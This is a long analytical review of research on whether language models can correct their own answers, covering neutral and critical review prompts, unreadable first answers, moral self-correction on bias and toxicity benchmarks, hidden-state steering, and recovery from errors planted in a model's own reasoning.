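The paper explains the harm done by critical prompts by assuming that they make a model change some of its answers at random. Let λ be the share of answers that are right on questions with k options, and let h be the share of answers the model switches. Switching turns hλ of all answers from right to wrong, but only h(1 − λ)/(k − 1) from wrong to right, because only one of the k − 1 other options is right. The loss exceeds the gain whenever λ is above 1/k, the expected accuracy of random guessing. With five options, an accuracy of 76% and 10% of answers switched, the model loses 7.6 percentage points and regains 0.6.

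The paper uses the same calculation to answer Huang and colleagues, who asked why a model that can correct itself would not answer correctly the first time. It calls the random switches hallucination and says they keep the first answer below the model's "true ability". But the second answer comes from the same model, so hallucination should affect that answer too unless the review somehow reduces hallucination. On this point, the paper again relies on the analogy with chain of thought.

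Its counts of changed answers provide a check on the assumption. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 changed 138 more right answers and 46 more wrong ones under the critical prompt than under the neutral prompt. These are 15% and 17%, respectively, of the right and wrong answers that GPT-3.5 kept under the neutral prompt, so the choice of which answers to change does look close to random. The choice of replacements does not, because 20 of the 46 additional changes to wrong answers (43%) corrected them, while random switching among the other four options would correct 25%.

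GSM8K is a harder test for the assumption because its answers are numbers, and a random change would almost never produce the right one. Under the critical prompt, GPT-3.5 changed 17 wrong answers to right ones and 9 right answers to wrong ones. It was therefore correcting some errors even under the prompt that is supposed to hide the ability.

### Small gains on almost every benchmark

The main experiment tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Besides CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, Dancheng Liu and colleagues used HotpotQA with the relevant passages supplied, logic and physics questions from the exam collection MMLU, questions about whether a sports scenario is plausible, and simple arithmetic word problems from SVAMP. The accuracies below are the paper's averages. The last column is calculated from the paper's percentages and the number of questions in each benchmark.

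| Model | First answer | Critical | Balanced | Neutral | Net gain with the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.84 | 69.07 | 73.50 | 75.93 | 38 of 3,498 questions |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.09 | 80.52 | 86.66 | 89.65 | 14 of 2,379 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 55.75 | 56.06 | 32 of 3,498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 71.78 | 74.76 | 21 of 2,179 |

With the neutral prompt, accuracy rose in 22 of the 23 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other, GPT-4 Turbo on the sports questions. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper reports that the average gain was statistically significant for every model. But about half of the gains amount to only three questions or fewer, and 16 of the 38 questions that GPT-3.5 gained come from HotpotQA, which has only 100 questions.

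The experiment also has no control that uses the same number of samples as the neutral procedure's three model calls, so it cannot show that the gains come from the model's judgment of its own answer.

The paper's counts for three of the models also show where the gains came from.

| Model and benchmark | Wrong at first | Critical prompt: repaired / damaged | Neutral prompt: repaired / damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
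| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 294 of 1,221 | 32 / 149 | 12 / 11 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 295 of 1,319 | 17 / 9 | 4 / 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 38 of 200 | 16 / 16 | 7 / 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 11 of 200 | 4 / 14 | 3 / 2 |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 415 of 1,221 | 41 / 31 | 11 / 3 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 702 of 1,319 | 51 / 47 | 26 / 11 |

In every row, models fixed fewer of their wrong answers with the neutral prompt than with the critical one. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-3.5 fixed 1.4% with the neutral prompt and 5.8% with the critical one. The neutral prompt therefore brought out less self-correction, if self-correction means fixing errors. It usually gave the better result because the drop in correct answers changed to wrong ones was larger than the drop in repairs.

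The neutral wording may imply approval of the model's answers. GPT-3.5 changed only 12 of its 1,319 answers on GSM8K after receiving it. The paper classifies a prompt as neutral based on its vocabulary and does not separately test whether the prompt pushes a model toward keeping its answers.

### What "universal" covers

The four models in the main experiment had all gone through post-training, so their results cannot show that self-correction exists without it. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may explain why some models resist biased prompts on some benchmarks.

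The argument also does not derive universality from the Transformer architecture, since the three-stage equation would apply equally to a recurrent network. The paper cites a mathematical result that longer outputs let Transformers solve harder problems, but notes in a footnote that this holds for some choice of weights, not necessarily the weights that training produces. "Universal" here means that the gain appeared across the models and benchmarks tested. The paper does not claim that it occurs in all Transformers, and its limitations section acknowledges how few models and datasets it covers.

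Later evidence makes even the narrower generalization doubtful. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* also used a temperature of zero and found that review slightly lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice part of BBEH for Mistral Large (27.75% to 26.50%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (35.0% to 34.5%), although both improved on the open-ended part. The drops are small and the review prompts were different, so these results do not refute a claim about neutral prompts, but they do show that a temperature of zero does not ensure that review improves accuracy.

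### Milder prompts in the earlier experiments

Dancheng Liu and colleagues cite non-zero temperature as one reason why Huang and colleagues found no self-correction. That applies to GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, which Huang and colleagues ran at temperature 1. They ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero, with three different feedback prompts, and accuracy still fell. These are the scores after one round of review:

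| Feedback prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | Llama 2 70B, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Assume the answer may be right or wrong, and report serious problems | 88.0 | 81.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| Decide whether the answer is correct and, if not, find the problems | 90.0 | 74.5 | 46.5 | 26.0 |
| Verify whether the answer is correct, and explain | 91.0 | 81.5 | 58.0 | 24.0 |

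The last prompt is close to the neutral one, and both teams tested the same version of GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the number of correct answers fell from 183 to 182 out of 200. With the neutral prompt, it rose from 189 to 190 out of 200. A net change of one question in either direction is no evidence for or against an ability to self-correct.

The disagreement over CommonsenseQA is larger. GPT-4 Turbo lost five questions out of 200 with the last prompt and gained six out of 1,221 with the neutral one. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 24.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A defender of the universal claim could plausibly argue that "correct" is a biased word, since the balanced prompts also contain it and lowered accuracy for most models. But that would mean a single ordinary word can decide the outcome. Neither study tested the neutral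 prompt on Llama 2, so whether it would have prevented the drop is unknown.

### Telling the model to keep answers it is sure of

A prompt can avoid damage without being neutral. In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) told models to keep their answer if they were very confident about it and to update it otherwise. If a model's second answer differed from its first, the researchers prompted it again to review both and give the best one. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium on five text benchmarks at temperature zero.

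Averaged over the benchmarks, the first step raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.7 points, depending on the model, and the two steps together raised it by 0.5 to 3.4 points. A critical prompt lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 17.1 points. Li and colleagues describe the improvement from the first step as consistent across all settings, but in their results accuracy fell in 2 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and did not change in another 2. With the second step, accuracy rose in all 20.

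They attribute the gains to the model's sense of its own confidence. In a preliminary experiment, they had GPT-3.5 answer 100 GSM8K problems ten times each. It answered 87 consistently and 13 inconsistently. The critical prompt lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.4% on the consistent group and raised it from 27.7% to 39.2% on the inconsistent group. A model that knew which group a problem belonged to could revise only its answers in the inconsistent group, where revision helps.

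Part of this contrast arises because the inconsistent group starts with much lower accuracy. To gain accuracy, it needs a repair rate only 0.4 times its damage rate, while the consistent group needs one about 4.8 times its damage rate. The same prompt could therefore help one group and harm the other even if the model judged its answers equally well in both. The inconsistent group is also very small.

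Other changes to the wording had effects of a similar size on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 scored 74.9% at first and 77.1% after the confidence prompt. Adding "find your problems" lowered the second score to 75.9%, which fits the view that critical words reduce accuracy. Adding "please" raised it by 0.8 points to 77.9%, so a half-point gain from neutral wording should be interpreted cautiously.

### Changed answers and newly readable answers

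The largest gains in the neutral-prompt study came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, though the larger models oddly started with lower scores. Dancheng Liu and colleagues ran the same three prompt sets on three sizes of the model, without saying whether they used the base or the post-trained versions. With the neutral prompt, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.22% to 85.52% for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 83.55% to 88.93% for the 7B model, and from 74.53% to 88.55% for the 14B model. The researchers tentatively suggest that larger models are better at self-correction.

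The 14B model started more than ten points below the 3B model on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, and about ten points below it on SVAMP. To reach 88.55% on GSM8K, it must have corrected at least 55% of its wrong answers, compared with 1.4% for GPT-3.5 and 3.7% for Mistral 7B with the same prompt. Even the critical prompt raised its score to 86.2%. Unreadable first answers would explain this pattern, since they can make almost any second request look helpful. The paper does not report how many answers were unreadable, so this is a guess.

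GPT-3.5's rise from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA may have a similar cause. Li and colleagues tested two other versions of GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions with context, and the models' first answers scored 51% and 61%. The versions and prompts differed, but 31% is still a suspiciously low first score.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen and colleagues give a way to separate the two effects. They count an unreadable answer as wrong, as most scoring programs do, and divide the change in accuracy into three parts:

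total change = content change + recovered − lost.

The content change covers only questions where both answers are readable. It is the share of all questions that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. "Recovered" is the share where the first answer is unreadable and the second is right. "Lost" is the share where the first answer is right and the second is unreadable. The measured change equals the content change plus "recovered" minus "lost".

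They applied this to 29 combinations of model and task. The models, all run at temperature zero, were Google's Gemma 4 12B and four sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included mathematics, programming, trivia and multiple-choice exams. Each model answered, briefly checked its reasoning for errors, and answered again, for up to two rounds.

The largest total gain came from Qwen 3.5 9B on 400 MMLU questions, where accuracy rose by 0.145, or 58 questions. A conventional report would have counted the whole gain as self-correction. On questions where both answers were readable, the net gain was only 3 questions, a content change of +0.008. The other 55 came from the 79 questions whose first answers were unreadable, and no correct first answer became unreadable.

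An unreadable first answer might still have been wrong, in which case the review could have corrected it. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the model's existing reasoning from before and after the review and added a request for the final answer. They then allowed the model to output only a valid option letter, or only digits for arithmetic problems, so that every answer was readable. For the 9B model on MMLU, the gain from review shrank from 0.145 to 0.053, which closed 67% of the gap between the total change and the content change. In the six cases where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the procedure closed 55% to 85% of the gap, with a median of 71%.

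When the researchers appended "Therefore, my final answer is" to the 9B model's unreadable MMLU answers, the model completed 66% of them correctly, compared with 70% after the full review. The model therefore did not need to reconsider anything to get most of these questions right.

Some of the remaining gain may be real. A response that reaches its length limit before stating an answer may contain unfinished reasoning, which the model can complete in a second turn. The content change leaves out all questions with such responses, so it can underestimate how much the review helped. Still, finishing a solution is different from finding an error in one. Chen and colleagues do not establish whether this kind of explanation is right or whether their added request itself prompted better answers.

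Unreadable answers can also make review look harmful. Qwen 3.5 2B lost 21.3 points on GSM8K with an early set of prompts, which often led models to reach the length limit before they restated their answer. It lost only 1.7 points after the researchers shortened the review and raised the limit. About two thirds of the difference came from changes in readability. The rest came from questions where both answers were readable, on which the net loss shrank from 9.0 points to 2.3.

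When both answers were readable, the larger models rarely changed them, except on trivia questions and code. Qwen 3.5 4B had a content gain of 3.0 points on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. In five of six cases, the two smallest models changed between 7% and 20% of their readable answers and lost 2 to 5 points. Those losses at temperature zero are evidence against a universal gain in accuracy, but they are not conclusive, because a request to check for "errors" would not qualify as neutral.

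The study has several weaknesses. The Qwen models were small, and their weights were compressed to 4 bits. Two much larger models gained 8 to 27.5 points with a net content change of zero, but 22% to 49% of their first answers were unreadable, so the readable ones may not be representative. The researchers did not register their plan publicly. They found the pattern in their first 16 cases and chose the rule for excluding unreliable cases after seeing failures.

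The replication was the wrong experiment for judging the neutral-prompt claim because it used the confidence prompt of Li and colleagues. On 400 GSM8K problems, Qwen 3.5 4B's accuracy went from 81.8% to 81.5%, while the 9B model's fell from 89.5% to 85.5%, then rose to 88.2% after the second step. The content change was zero for the first model and +0.005 for the second. Part of the drop occurred because the protocol marked answers with double hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings. OpenAI had withdrawn the original version of GPT-3.5, so the failure to replicate is weak evidence about the original result.

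Nobody has published the same breakdown for the neutral prompt. Answers that the scoring program could not read the first time could plausibly account for most of Qwen 2.5 14B's gain and much of GPT-3.5's gain on HotpotQA. The remaining gains are a few questions per benchmark, and the published accuracies don't show whether the model corrected an error or just gave a readable answer the second time.

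## Tests on bias, toxicity and moral judgement

A request to make an answer unbiased or a sentence less toxic tells the model what the result should be like, whereas a request to check a sum does not tell it the right sum. The second answer may therefore be better only because the model followed a new instruction, not because it found a fault in its first answer. Moral instructions are meant to give this kind of hint, which Dancheng Liu and colleagues tried to keep out of their prompts before they called self-correction universal.

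BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was not comfortable using the phone. There isn't enough information to tell, so the right answer is "can't be determined", as it is for every ambiguous question in BBQ. A model told not to rely on stereotypes can choose that option without working out why "the grandfather" was wrong.

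### An instruction added to the question

The claim that large language models can morally self-correct comes from Anthropic's *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, trained with between 50 and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards responses people prefer.

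The researchers added a sentence to the question, such as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", and compared the results with answers to the question alone. In another condition, the model first wrote about how it could avoid bias. The models never saw an earlier answer of their own, so "self-correct" meant avoiding an answer that the model would otherwise have given, rather than revising one when prompted.

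On BBQ, the bias score is 0 for a model with no bias and 1 for one whose answers all fit a negative stereotype. The instruction alone reduced the 175-billion-parameter model's score by about 43%, and the instruction and written reasoning together reduced it by about 84%. Accuracy stayed high in every condition on versions of the questions that supply the missing fact, for example that the grandson was struggling with the app, so the models were not simply choosing "can't be determined" whenever they received the instruction.

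The second experiment measured how closely a model's choice of "her" for 60 occupations correlated with the real share of women in them. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. In the largest model, it fell to nearly 0 when the model was told to avoid stereotypes and wrote out its reasoning, and rose to nearly 1 when the model was told to match the statistics. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which result is better.

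In the third experiment, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class, and only the student's race varies. When instructed to be fair, the largest model was 15% less likely to admit Black students than white ones after 50 steps of RLHF. The gap closed at about 600 steps, and after 1,000 steps the model favored Black students by 10%. If the model were detecting and removing its own discrimination, the difference should have settled near zero.

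Ganguli and colleagues attribute the results to the models' ability to follow instructions and to understand concepts such as discrimination, which the models learned from their training data. This explanation does not require a model to detect its own errors.

Anthropic's researchers also conclude that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. BBQ is weak evidence for this threshold because the smaller models had bias scores near zero without any instruction, which left little to reduce. (A model that guesses between the two people at random also scores zero.) The pronoun experiment is better evidence because the correlation without the instruction was similar at every size, and the instruction lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. Later models don't share the threshold. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reports success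 with a 3.8-billion-parameter model after safety training. Because every model in Anthropic's experiments had some RLHF, the results don't show whether a base model would also self-correct.

### Telling better answers from worse ones

A model that corrects its answers by judging them should be able to tell a better answer from a worse one. Qi, Guangliang Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Moral Self-correction An Innate Capability of Large Language Models?* and concluded that moral self-correction is not innate. Liu, of Michigan State University, has written a series of papers on the subject.

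They first measured how much several methods improved the answers of Mistral 7B, a model they chose because it follows instructions well but has had no safety training. The outside feedback came from a DeepSeek model, which commented on each answer without giving its own. These are some of the results on BBQ after the final round, as the percentage of unbiased answers:

| Kind of bias | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction + chain of thought | Feedback | Feedback + chain of thought |
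|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58.6 | 87.0 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Disability | 69.4 | 88.1 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| Nationality | 82.5 | 95.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Religion | 89.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 |

Compared with the bare instruction, chain of thought improved results for 10 of the 11 kinds of bias, and feedback improved them for all 11. On RealToxicity, where the model completes sentences that tend to lead to offensive text, the instruction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.070 to 0.036 and feedback lowered it to 0.023. Chain of thought made no real difference on that test. Combining the methods often added nothing. On religion, the instruction and feedback together scored 94.3%, below either one alone. When the context contained both feedback and the model's earlier reasoning, the model tended to follow the reasoning.

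The near-perfect scores on BBQ are weaker evidence than they seem, because Qi and colleagues used only the ambiguous questions. A model that always chose "cannot answer" would score 100% on these.

To test judgement on RealToxicity, the researchers drew two responses at random from the same series of revisions and asked the model which was less toxic. They reasoned that if the model corrects itself by recognizing toxicity, it should choose correctly at least as often as its revisions reduce toxicity. Four of the six methods fell short of that standard, though all six clearly outperformed the model without the self-correction context.

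The judgement test sets a stricter standard than it appears to, because its two responses could come from any of five rounds, while a revision counted as successful if the last response was less toxic than the first. Six of the ten possible pairs leave out the first response, and later responses may barely differ. A person might also hesitate over which response is less toxic in the paper's example, where one sentence fragment includes "racial profiling and excessive force" and the other includes "continuing the dialogue for meaningful change".

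The BBQ version has a more basic problem, because it asks the model to identify a stereotyped group instead of comparing answers. One question, for instance, describes a bisexual friend and a gay friend and asks which group people generally stereotype. For four of the six kinds of bias tested, accuracy was lower with the self-correction context than without it. But a model can rate "cannot answer" as the better answer without being able to identify the group the question's author had in mind. An instruction to avoid stereotypes may also make a model less likely to name a stereotyped group, which would lower its score for a reason unrelated to judgement.

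Qi and colleagues also added weak evidence about one of the people to the BBQ questions. Accuracy fell for every method and every kind of bias, by about 30% for race and gender combined and by 2% to 19% for the rest. In nearly 45% of the 36 tests, the model did worse than the baseline without self-correction. That baseline seems to have been measured on the original questions, since comparing the published figures that way gives about the same share. If so, the comparison is unfair, because the added evidence might have hurt the model just as much without self-correction.

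The paper concludes that models do not acquire moral self-correction in pre-training. These tests cannot establish that, because they all used a post-trained model, and the finding that fine-tuning can improve self-correction does not show that it was absent before. The scope of the claim has also changed between versions. The November 2024 version has a question as its title and tests only Mistral 7B, yet predicts that its conclusions will extend to reasoning. Other versions state the answer in their titles. One is called *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* and another *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*. The second, narrower title fits the evidence better. The latest version, from January 2026, adds Gemma 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

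In a later study, *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case that correction and diagnosis are separate. They took BBQ questions that a model had answered correctly after the instruction, showed it a biased answer to each, and asked whether that answer stereotyped a particular group. The model was right in 66.6% of cases for gender, 64.9% for age and 63.2% for nationality, where guessing yes or no would give about 50%. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the whole diagnosis task was 61% to 63%. If the first figures come from a similar model, success at correction seems to be almost no help in predicting success at diagnosis.

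They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on short texts that described a situation, a biased conclusion and the stereotype behind it. Self-correction accuracy fell for gender (89.1% to 81.5%) and age (84.1% to 64.9%) and rose for nationality (90.7% to 93.0%). Diagnosis accuracy moved the opposite way each time. In further experiments with other texts, leaving out the statement that a stereotype was present usually improved self-correction, while leaving out the sentence about what to do, such as treating men and women equally, made it much worse. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats diagnosis as a skill to train, and tests whether the trained model's diagnoses help other models correct their errors.

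### What the instruction changes inside the network

Other experiments looked for the effect of moral instructions in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic text from the hidden states of Mistral 7B. The classifier's weights give a direction associated with toxicity, and they measured how closely the hidden states aligned with that direction.

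From the 23rd layer onward, the hidden states with and without the instruction differed slightly, with scores of about 0.98 at best and 1.03 at worst on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is less toxic. The researchers therefore proposed that moral self-correction is "superficial", a shortcut to better output that leaves most of the immoral content in the hidden states. But an experimenter cannot tell from the size of a shift how much it affects the output, and has to produce the shift directly to find out.

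*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested moral self-correction in six post-trained models with 2.6 to 7 billion parameters. Unlike Anthropic's models, these had to revise a response they had already written. Two prompts asked for less toxic text or a more moral action, and two asked for the reverse. Separate classifiers scored the results. The table shows scores before and after one revision. The moral score is the classifier's probability that the action follows social norms.

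| Model | Toxicity, asked to reduce it | Toxicity, asked to increase it | Moral score, asked to raise it | Moral score, asked to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.63 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.88 | 0.85 → 0.99 | 0.86 → 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.27 → 0.07 | 0.02 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.91 → 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.65 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.84 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.89 → 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.57 → 0.19 | 0.02 → 0.78 | 0.87 → 0.99 | 0.88 → 0.09 |
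| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.02 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.05 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.02 → 0.60 | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.87 → 0.03 |

Every model revised its responses in the requested direction on every task, making good responses worse as readily as it improved bad ones. Shorter prompts that asked for more toxic text without explicitly demanding hate speech or profanity had much less effect, raising toxicity by only 0.07 to 0.21. The paper says that weakening the prompts for immoral actions also removed their effect, but its results show that the weaker prompts still lowered the moral score by 0.72 to 0.87.

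To see what had changed inside, Lee and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the first response and over those of the revision, and subtracted one from the other:

shift = mean state of revision − mean state of first response.

A separately built "steering vector" for toxicity was the model's average internal state for non-toxic texts minus its average for toxic texts. Another was the average for moral actions minus the average for immoral ones. The shifts caused by prompts pointed partly along these vectors, or against them when the prompt asked for worse output. The similarity was clearly greater than for random directions or for a neutral request to be more concise. It also held for vectors built from unrelated collections of text.

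This similarity is not very surprising, because the shift comes from the responses themselves. Subtracting a toxic response from a cleaner one should resemble subtracting toxic texts from clean ones, even if a person had written both responses.

The injection experiment is more informative. The researchers added the average shift to the hidden states while the model wrote a first response, without asking it to revise. This reduced toxicity in all six models by more than the full revision prompt did, although the comparison favors injection because it uses the layer and strength that worked best for each model. The result shows that a shift of this kind can change what a model writes. The paper's description of steering as the "driver" of self-correction implies that the prompt works only through that shift, which the experiment does not show. To show that, the researchers would have to block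 the shift while the prompt was present and see whether the improvement disappeared.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The internal effect and the poor judgement are compatible, because an instruction to be less toxic can push the network toward less toxic text without the network comparing its drafts. In Anthropic's experiments, instructions to avoid stereotypes also changed the models' answers when there was no draft. Poor judgement would be a problem for accounts in which self-correction depends on accurate judgement, such as *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction Through In-Context Alignment*, which shows that models can refine their responses when their self-examinations are fairly accurate. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does not require accurate judgement. In this explanation,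 repeated instructions activate moral concepts, which reduce the model's uncertainty until its performance settles.

The disagreement is mainly over the word "superficial". The 2024 study concluded that self-correction is superficial because the shift was small. The injection results weaken that inference, because changing the hidden states in the same general way had a large effect on the output. The word is easier to defend if it means that a model can improve an answer without recognizing what was wrong with it, as the diagnosis results suggest.

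Moral prompts reliably steer the post-trained models tested, but this is not evidence that the models have an innate ability to detect errors. A better test would ask models to review their answers without mentioning bias or toxicity, and would include answers that need no change. It would also have to include base models, which may not follow the request at all.

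## Experiments that plant an error in the model's own text

A prompt to review an answer can hint that something is wrong or, like the moral instructions, describe a better answer. Researchers can avoid both by planting an error in a solution that the model is still writing. The experimenter alters a step in the partial solution, then has the model continue it as its own unfinished response, without asking it to check anything. If the model still reaches the right answer, it has recovered from the error.

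Strong models make few mistakes of their own on easy problems, so experimenters plant them. They then know where the mistake is and can give many models the same one. The drawback is that a model might never have made that mistake itself.

One problem used by Silver and colleagues shows two possible outcomes. Cynthia eats a serving of ice cream every night and buys cartons of 15 servings for $4 each. Over 60 days she needs four cartons, which cost $16. The planted error changed 15 servings to 20, which leads to three cartons and $12. Mistral's Nemo 12B made an implicit recovery, dividing 60 by 15 and answering $16 without mentioning the 20 in its own text. QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, made an explicit correction. It first followed the error to $12, then wrote "Wait a minute, but let me double-check that", reread the problem and changed its answer to $16.

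A model can make an implicit recovery without detecting the error. In another problem, the planted text subtracted two people's weights when the question asked for their sum. Google's Gemma 2 27B completed "125 pounds - 498 pounds" with "= 623 pounds", which is the correct answer to the problem even though it is not the result of the subtraction.

### Recovery rates in seven models

Silver and colleagues had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then planted an error, such as a shifted decimal point or a swapped operator, and the original model finished the solution. In a second version, Llama 3.1 405B also wrote the opening, so that every model continued the same text. Llama 3.1 405B graded only the final answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

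| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error in own opening | GSM8K, error in Llama's opening | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error in own opening | MATH-500, error in Llama's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 50.8 |
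| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

All seven models recovered at least sometimes, including the five that their developers did not advertise as reasoning models. Silver and colleagues describe the models as open-weight, although they make an exception for Command R7B in their appendix. They conclude that strong models have a latent ability to correct themselves, which reinforcement learning amplifies. However, they ran all seven as chat assistants and name no base model, so the results cannot show that the ability exists before post-training.

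The low rates for the three smallest models are weak evidence that they can self-correct at all. Silver and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 405B to make changes that would lead to a wrong answer, but they don't report checking that the changes did. If a change was harmless, a correct final answer would still count as a recovery. Harmless changes might also explain why Gemma kept 44% of its error-free score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 13% on the easier GSM8K. The answer to a competition problem may depend less on the first 100 tokens of its long solution.

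A model could also seem to recover from an error by remembering the answer to a familiar problem. A test for this used 100 GSM8K problems in two forms, the original and a version with substituted details. When its response began with a planted error, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 40% of the originals and 41% of the altered problems, and Qwen 2.5 72B on 39% and 46%. Memorized answers therefore probably don't explain these models' recoveries.

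The surrounding text strongly affected QwQ's results. On GSM8K, it solved 66.4% of the problems when it continued its own opening, but only 24.0% when it continued Llama's. QwQ habitually questions its work, but it often failed to do so when continuing text written in another style. DeepSeek-R1 recovered about equally well in both cases.

### The same error from the user and from the model

A model that leaves a planted error alone may be unable to recognize it, or may recognize it only in someone else's text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own output. The benchmark has three levels of complexity:

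- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3
- 1,313 GSM8K problems in which GPT-4.1 had introduced a mistake into the reasoning
- 448 competition problems with real wrong solutions from a version of GPT-4

For the second set, Tsui had another model follow the faulty reasoning and dropped six problems where it did not lead to the wrong answer. The main experiment covered 14 non-reasoning models, some of them Qwen 3 models with their thinking mode switched off. All ran at temperature zero with at most 1,024 new tokens. The self-correction blind spot is

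1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

This measure is 0% if the model corrects both equally often and 100% if it never corrects its own output. It averaged 64.5% across models and datasets. The table shows average accuracy, including results when Tsui added a revision marker after the error in the model's output.

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Competition problems |
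|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's output, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Model's output, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Model's output, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

Lack of knowledge cannot explain these gaps. Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B each corrected about one of the 286 trivial errors in their own output, though both can surely add 1 and 1. Qwen3 14B did much better on the competition problems, correcting 25.4% of the errors.

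Part of the reason is that several models stopped. After "The answer is 3", the most probable next token may be the one that ends the response, and Tsui counted an empty continuation as a failure. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a new response, and a user who states a question together with an answer seems to be inviting comment on the answer. The comparison therefore changes both who made the error and whether the context calls for more text.

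The speaker's role itself seems to matter. Tsui shifted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B along a direction associated with conversational role, and the model's accuracy on the GSM8K errors rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The model reached 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the shift closed only part of the gap.

### What appending "Wait" shows

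Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 64.5% to about 7%. This does not mean that the models corrected 89.3% of their errors, and they still got about half of the competition problems wrong.

The result is nevertheless good evidence of latent ability in these post-trained models, because adding "Wait" didn't change their weights or give them any information about the right answer. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 91.8% over the three datasets, slightly above the 90.8% of its reasoning-trained relative DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 32B rose from 4.6% to 79.1%, compared with 89.4% in its thinking mode. Adding any word prevents a model from stopping immediately, but "Wait" beat "But" and "However" by more than 18 points on GSM8K, so its meaning probably matters too. A neutral word would have been a useful control.

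Tsui suggests that the models rarely write "wait" by themselves because their post-training data seldom contain it. In ordinary instruction datasets, only 5% to 10% of responses included a revision marker. In OpenThoughts3, a dataset written by a reasoning model, the median response had 170 markers. The explanation is plausible, although longer responses contain more of almost every word. It doesn't establish where the ability to self-correct came from. Tsui calls the non-reasoning models "base models" in one comparison, but they had all gone through post-training. To find out whether the ability predates post-training, researchers would have to plant errors in the text of pre-training checkpoints.

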